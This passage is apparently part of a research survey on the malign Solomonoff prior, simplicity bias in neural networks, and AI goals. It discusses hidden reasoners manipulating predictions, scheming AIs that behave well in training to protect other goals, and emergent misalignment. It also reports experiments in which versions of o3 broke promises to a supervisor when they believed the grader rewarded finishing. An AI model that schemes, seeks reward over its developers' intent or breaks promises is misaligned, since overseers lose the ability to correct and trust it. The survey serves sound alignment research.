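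Premise 5 depends on a comparison of lengths. The figures in this table are invented to show how it works.

| Part of the description | Honest program (bits) | Malign hypothesis (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics and starting state | 200 | 200 |
| Where to read the data | 300 | 40 |
| The reasoners decide to try | 0 | 10 |
| Which important data stream they imitate | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 500 | 350 |

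The honest program has to specify one camera on one planet in our universe, and how to convert the camera's physical state into bits. The reasoners' program only has to specify a place they control. The reasoners then choose among the streams that feed important decisions, and 100 bits are enough to select one of 2^100 such streams. With these figures, the malign hypothesis has a 150-bit advantage, or odds of about 10^45 to 1.

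Cole Wyeth, previously a sceptic, discusses a similar calculation by Wei Dai in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Dai gives both universes the same laws, so that only the starting conditions and the pointers to the data can differ. The reasoners can save further bits by ignoring users whose reference machines make their universe complicated. Xu guesses that this lets them concentrate on a fraction of universes between one in a million and one in a billion, and that focusing on important decisions gains them another factor of 1,000.

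A program could take the same shortcut without containing any reasoners who might corrupt its predictions. It could search through simple universes for data streams that someone uses to make important decisions, and predict one of those. But its code would have to define an important decision. One critic guessed that this would take about 30 bits, compared with 80 to 100 for a program that relies on evolved reasoners. Christiano replied that the reasoners could leave some easily described mark in their universe, and that a program that looks for the mark would be shorter than one that looks for important decisions. Both sides are relying on intuition, and an error of 50 or 60 bits would reverse the critic's result.

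### Whether the reasoners could do it

Premise 4 assumes that the reasoners inside a program can influence what it prints. A standard reference machine computes on work tapes and writes its results to a separate output tape that it can never read, so the reasoners can't see what their program has printed. For every program that prints 1 in a given situation, there is also an equally short one that prints 0. Critics conclude that the reasoners have almost no idea how to control the output. The reasoners might also believe that someone runs their program only as long as its output fits the data, in which case they would expect a deliberate error to end their world.

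Christiano's reply is that they have to be right in only some of the programs that contain them. If they guess wrong about the output, the program fails to match the data and is eliminated. Uncertainty about which signal counts as a 1 carries a one-bit penalty, which also applies to the honest program. The reasoners can also hedge by writing the same message in the highest-energy events in their universe, in one cell over many time steps, and in vast numbers of ordinary recordings. Whoever built our camera made no such effort, so a rule that extracts its data is probably longer than one that extracts the reasoners' message. As for the end of their world, Christiano was thinking of a user who estimates the prior by abstract reasoning and never runs the programs. His reply refutes the claim that the reasoners can have no influence, but how much influence they have still depends on bit counts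 like the ones above.

Another objection, to premise 5, is that the reasoners live inside a computation, so although they could affect the universal prior, they can't compute it or simulate anyone who does. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation, but they couldn't affect that approximation. Practical methods favour programs that run quickly, and a program that evolves a civilisation, which then simulates other civilisations, is extremely slow.

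Defenders answer that manipulation needs only rough knowledge. An expert on a panel can guess how a government will judge its advisers without building a copy of the government. But the reasoners, unlike the expert, also have to reproduce a long stream of data exactly, and nobody has shown that their approximations would be good enough for that.

The reasoners might also decide that the project isn't worth the computing power, or expect rivals with opposite aims to cancel their efforts. Xu answers that weight falls exponentially with program length, so a single simple universe may face no serious rival for a given decision. If there are 100 equal rivals, each can act with a probability of 1% and otherwise leave the decision to the others. Wyeth adds that the reasoners probably have to evolve fairly early, because it may take many bits to point to a very late moment in their universe. They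 must also care a lot about universes other than their own, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.

### Whether data would expose them

The regret bound is a difficulty for premise 6, because a malign hypothesis that keeps mispredicting eventually loses to the honest program. But the reasoners can choose when to mispredict, so the bound gives little protection to a user whose first important decision is irreversible. With a lead of 150 bits, the malign hypothesis could assign a probability of 1/1000 to the actual outcome on 15 separate occasions, losing about 10 bits each time, before the honest program caught up.

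The guarantee is even weaker when predictions affect the world. If the data depend on the output of an incomputable predictor, there may be no program that describes their source, and so no correct program to eventually outweigh the malign ones. AIXI also has the problem that the dogmatic prior exposed, because a malign hypothesis can make false predictions about actions AIXI doesn't take without losing weight.

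Wyeth nevertheless expects data to help. A hypothesis that includes an intervention has to specify when it happens, which adds little to the hypothesis's length only if that moment has a short description. Such moments become rarer over time, as do the round numbers at which the universal prior assigns a relatively high probability to a run of ones breaking. A civilisation that passes many of these moments undisturbed should come to doubt that anyone will intervene, although this could take many years. In Dai's version of the argument, however, the simulators' combined weight need not fall, because they abandon each simulation some time after they intervene and start another from the latest undisturbed state.

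### The agent's own point of view

The honest program needs 300 bits for the camera because each of Solomonoff's hypotheses is a program that prints the predictor's own data. Even a program that describes our universe perfectly must therefore also specify where in it those data arise. Vanessa Kosoy's usual example, which Wyeth repeats, is that the data could have come from inside a star or a random dust cloud.

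Conversations with Kosoy, Sam Eisenstat and others about this feature persuaded Wyeth to take the argument seriously. People know that whatever makes predictions about our universe is also part of it. Solomonoff induction does not assume this, so it treats the fact that its data come from a reasoning machine as a coincidence that needs explaining. A universe whose inhabitants care only about influencing decision-makers explains the coincidence with little added complexity. If the hypotheses described the world without singling out the agent's data, they would not need the added complexity of the pointer, and the malign ones would lose much of their advantage, though they would still be in the prior.

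David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) makes the argument without the universal prior. In its example, humanity asks a superintelligent oracle whether humanity's president, looking back in ten years, will approve of going to war with aliens or of giving in to their demands. The oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so there are many such simulations and it is probably in one. It also concludes that the most likely simulators share the aliens' values and will show it an approving president only if it recommends giving in. It therefore predicts approval for giving in, although in the real world humanity would have won the war. In Christiano's version, the simulation hypothesis gets its high probability from a short description instead of from a large number of simulations.

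Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for a probability. Suppose simulated cases outnumber the real one by 999 to 1, but the decision affects a million times as much in the real case. The real case should then get about 1,000 times as much weight as all the simulated ones together. Weighting the cases this way would protect the users, but they would need a separate forecast for each case, and an oracle that reports one probability has already combined those forecasts.

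Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and Matolcsi doubts that any of this will matter in the real world soon, because there are more ordinary reasons to distrust such an oracle. Their caution seems right. Although no objection clearly refutes the argument, it depends on a long series of favourable guesses and concerns a prior that no physical machine can use.

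Ebtekar and Cohen use the fear behind the dogmatic prior in a safety design. Their AIXI-like agent believes that penalties far worse than any it has experienced are possible, and it defers to a trusted mentor whenever its expected reward falls too low. They prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor. They also prove that, for a given kind of event with a simple description, the agent never causes such an event before a mentor does if the imagined penalty is large enough. However, the agent is incomputable and might build a successor without the same restraint.

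## Simplicity bias in neural networks and the goals that training produces

No physical machine can use the universal prior, but every neural network has an inductive bias. A network computes a function set by many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs fit the data. Large networks have enough weights to memorise their training data, yet they usually do well on data they were not trained on. Their bias must therefore favour functions that generalise, even though far more functions fit the same training data without generalising.

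### Random weights and simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, chose a network's weights at random and recorded which function it computed, much as Solomonoff's theory uses coin flips to choose a program for the reference machine. Each function took seven yes-or-no inputs and returned yes or no. A list of 128 answers, one for each combination of inputs, describes such a function completely, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The network had 10 layers of 40 units, and the team drew its weights 100 million times. They measured a function's complexity K by how short a Lempel–Ziv compressor, similar to the one used for zip files, could make its list of answers.

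The probability that a random network computed a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity, as in the universal prior. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. A uniform choice among all 2^128 functions would almost always pick a complicated one.

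To test whether this bias explains good generalisation, the team weakened it by drawing the weights of networks with tanh units from a wider distribution, which makes complicated functions more common. The team trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half, and a learner that picks one at random scores no better than chance on the other half. When the target function was simple, the weakly biased network made significantly more errors than the strongly biased one. When the target was very complicated, both did poorly, roughly as expected from the no-free-lunch theorems.

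Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakened bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. That wasn't enough, because complicated functions are so numerous. If, for example, a function's probability fell with its complexity K as 2^(−0.8K) instead of 2^(−K), the total probability at complexity K would grow as 2^(0.2K), and functions of complexity 100 would together be about a thousand times as probable as those of complexity 50.

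Developers train networks with gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, rather than by picking weights at random. In these small networks, though, the functions that gradient descent found were close to those that Bayes' rule predicts from the random draws. The team saw a similar pattern in larger networks that learned to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, where weakening the bias again raised the error, but they could not calculate the full Bayesian prediction for those networks. They suspect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases that the training procedure adds.

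Sterkenburg objects to reading this result as evidence for *the* simplicity bias of Solomonoff's theory, because a match with one type of compressor identifies only one bias among many. Sterkenburg treats the match as a starting point for asking which kinds of data the bias suits. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other complexity measures, which makes the choice of compressor less important, but none of those measures is Kolmogorov complexity.

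### Small weights and short programs

A theorem from 2026 does connect networks to Kolmogorov complexity. Most developers use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, and it often improves generalisation. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that applies the same layer again and again and stores each weight as a multiple of some fixed step δ. For a function f, the smallest weights θ that compute it satisfy

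min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The norm ‖θ‖ₚ measures the total size of the weights. If every non-zero weight has the smallest size allowed, the left side is just the number of non-zero weights. For a function whose shortest program is a million bits long, the formula gives about 50,000.

Musat proves that a network with N non-zero weights can be written as a program of about N log₂ N bits, because the program has to list the position of each of those weights, which takes about log₂ N bits per weight. In the other direction, Musat shows how to store a program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights, with about log₂ N bits per non-zero weight, and how to build a network that reads and runs it.

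So if weight decay has the right strength, the best possible solution to the training problem compresses the data about as well as the best single hypothesis under a prior of 2^(−K). But Musat's theorems describe only that best solution, and nobody has shown that practical training finds it. Musat also found that among very wide looped networks with independently drawn random weights, either almost none have a small norm or almost none ever produce output. The 2^(−K) pattern in Mingard's small networks may therefore not carry over to this architecture.

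Another measure of simplicity is the learning coefficient, which for well-behaved statistical models equals half the number of parameters. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove that the universal prior's total loss on n data points exceeds that of a model's best parameter setting by at most about the learning coefficient times log n, plus a constant. For a well-behaved model with 10 parameters and 1,000 data points, the bound is about 50 bits plus the constant. The theorem relates this measure to the universal prior's in one direction only, because some other program may give the universal prior a lower loss.

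### The same behaviour from different goals

These results concern the functions that networks learn. Mingard's networks classify bit strings and images, and it would be odd to attribute goals to them. Attributing a goal to a system means predicting that it will keep acting to bring about some outcome in situations that differ from its training. A bias toward simple functions limits which goals a network can have, but we can't infer from it which description of a goal will be simple for the network.

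Hume's problem also arises in training. Suppose a system does what its developers intend in every training situation. Its behaviour fits the goal "do what the developers intend", but it also fits "do what they intend until conditions change". Since the training record doesn't distinguish between these goals, which one the system learns depends on the inductive bias, as did the choice between "print 1 forever" and the switching program.

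The best-known experiment on goal misgeneralization used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, then moved it. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward on every training level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar failure in a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise the hospital that took an X-ray instead of signs of the disease.

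The CoinRun experiment shows that an agent's competence can carry over to new levels when the intended goal does not. It does not show that running right is simpler than looking for a coin, because it did not measure the complexity of either goal. The agents also had no representation of being trained, which matters for the more worrying version of the argument.

### Does simplicity favour schemers?

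A schemer, in this literature, is an AI system that behaves well in training because it understands that it is in training and wants to protect some other goal for later. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that a preference for simplicity may produce schemers. The argument has four steps:

1. A sufficiently capable system has a model of the world, which includes the fact that developers are training it and will change it if it misbehaves.
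2. Almost any long-term goal then gives the system a reason to behave well, since misbehaviour would lead to changes that might remove the goal.
3. What humans want is complicated, whereas some of these other goals have very short descriptions.
4. Training that favours short descriptions will therefore favour a schemer with a simple goal over a system that has the intended one.

The schemer doesn't need to store its plan of behaving well for now, because it can work the plan out from its goal and its knowledge of the situation. Similarly, a malign hypothesis needs no extra bits to encode its plan.

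Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) separates this simplicity argument from a counting argument, which holds that schemers are likely because so many goals would lead to scheming. Under a prior of 2^(−length), both arguments concern the total weight of the goals that lead to scheming. If the intended goal takes 60 bits, a single rival of 50 bits has 1,024 times its weight. A set of 1,024 rivals of 60 bits each has the same combined weight as that single rival, although none of them is simpler than the intended goal.

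In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against the counting argument. They pointed out that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalise, because the functions that fit the training data and fail on new data vastly outnumber the ones that succeed. Networks do generalise, so counting the possibilities is a poor guide to what training finds. In Mingard's experiment, for example, about 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half, but the strongly biased network still found ones that generalised well when the target was simple.

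Hubinger replied that the count should run over settings of the weights, or over programs weighted by length, instead of over functions. Counted that way, the argument no longer predicts that networks fail to generalise. But it is also much weaker, because its conclusion now depends on how much weight a network's bias gives to each goal, which the number of possible goals doesn't determine. Belrose and Pope's criticism doesn't show that schemers are rare either, since a bias towards functions that classify bit strings well may still favour the wrong goal.

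Schemers have to reason about training and about their own goal while they do the task, so training that rewards quick answers would disfavor them, as Hubinger noted. Whether their shorter description length outweighs this disadvantage depends on how much shorter it is.

### Simple for which network?

Step 3 assumes that human intentions are complicated. They surely are for a network with random weights and no knowledge of people. But developers now usually start with a pretrained model, which has learned from a vast amount of human writing and already represents ideas such as honesty and helpfulness. If such a model represented a million concepts, 20 bits would be enough to specify any one of them, so a schemer could save at most 20 bits by having a simpler goal. Carlsmith also thought the saving might be small for a system that already has a rich model of the world.

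Ebtekar and colleagues replace absolute simplicity with accessibility from a vantage point, which seems more useful here than Kolmogorov complexity. But some rivals to the intended goal are also accessible to a pretrained model. Its training text covers AI systems, graders and rewards as well as honesty, so "do whatever earns a high score" also has a short description. Pretraining gives less reason to expect very crude goals, such as running to the right, but it doesn't make the intended goal the most accessible.

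Christiano's *Better priors as a safety problem* (2020) raises a different worry about the language of the prior. Fitting a neural network implicitly uses a prior that differs from the one people would endorse on reflection. Christiano argued that this mismatch may hurt systems with some goals more than others. A system that is supposed to help people has to answer hard questions about what they would want, and a poor prior may give it bad answers. A system with a simple goal may never need to ask those questions, so it could do well with the same prior. He also thought that a poor prior could allow training to produce reasoners that use a better prior and predict well for reasons of their own. He understood the failure of Solomonoff induction in the same way. He suggested learning a better prior from human judgement, which would address the cause directly but require people to judge hypotheses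 that may be far too large for them to read.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, show how a pretrained model generalises when the data fit more than one rule. A set of harmful medical advice fits both "give harmful medical advice" and "give harmful advice about everything". Models trained on one narrow kind of harmful data often give harmful answers to unrelated questions too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and Betley and colleagues first observed it in models they had trained to write insecure code.

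In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by adding nine very small trainable components to a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They also found that models they had misaligned in different ways represented misalignment similarly. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), their later work directly compared general and narrow misalignment and found the general form much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. This is the closest thing to evidence that a general disposition is simpler for a pretrained model than a restricted one.

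In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues tried to steer a model toward a narrower solution by testing 29 schedules for changing the size of the training steps over time. No schedule produced a model that fitted the risky financial advice it was learning at least as well while staying better aligned elsewhere. All of them may have led to the same solution, so the test leaves open whether another method would reach a narrow one.

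One of their datasets suggests another explanation. They trained models on chemistry questions from an online forum, paired with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer. Both versions caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. A model can't have learned a harmful goal from good chemistry answers, so part of the effect may come from the model forgetting its earlier safety training.

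Li, Dai and colleagues challenge the idea of a general disposition more directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). For 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to that data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures are for the layer with the strongest correlation, though the pattern held across many layers. The automated judge that scored the answers agreed only moderately with human scores (a correlation of 0.60).

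The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as computer code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Models trained on medical advice and models trained on financial advice had very similar internal directions associated with misalignment (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Soligo and colleagues' finding of a shared representation therefore seems to hold only among datasets with a similar format.

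*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows how easily such results can mislead, because a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of that effect came from a difference in response length. On the whole, these experiments show that what a model already represents shapes how training generalises. They give weaker support to the claim that a model adopts a simple, general goal, because harmful behaviour that fades with distance from the training data looks more like a habit spreading to similar prompts.

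### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated program, scores the model's work, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. This makes doing what the grader rewards a rival goal that is harder to rule out. A model with this goal, which Højmark and colleagues call a reward-seeker, behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

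To tell the two apart, they changed what models believed by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Stating these preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but capable models often recognise such prompts as tests. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

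| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Breaks promise when it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise when it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The versions came from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that the public used. The trend toward the grader also appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied. When the documents set users against developers and left the grader out, the models' choices changed comparatively little over training. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training that taught it to cheat on tests raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

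This experiment is better evidence about goals than CoinRun or emergent misalignment, because it changed a model's belief about what earns reward, and the model's behaviour changed accordingly. It doesn't show whether a model values reward for its own sake or, like a schemer, seeks it to protect another goal, since both kinds of model would respond to the documents in the same way. The experiment also didn't measure the complexity of any goal.

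Still, a link to simplicity is plausible. Suppose a model can learn either a separate 5-bit habit for each training environment or a single 30-bit rule, "find out what the grader rewards and do it". The habits are simpler for four environments, at 20 bits in total, but for a hundred they take 500 bits and the rule is far simpler. Similarly, in a toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently diverse training makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very improbable. The model's starting point matters too. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which reinforcement learning amplifies tendencies the model already has.

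Diversity alone doesn't favour "do what the grader rewards" over "do what the developers intend", because each is a single rule that covers every environment. Grading errors favour the first rule, because whenever the grader rewards something unintended, a reward-seeker scores higher and training pushes the model away from the intended rule. In CoinRun, developers could add levels with the coin somewhere else, where an agent that only ran right would lose reward. Adding situations works less well against a reward-seeker, which can adapt to whatever the new grader rewards. Even with a perfect grader, the two rules would earn the same reward in every training environment, so training couldn't penalise the wrong one.
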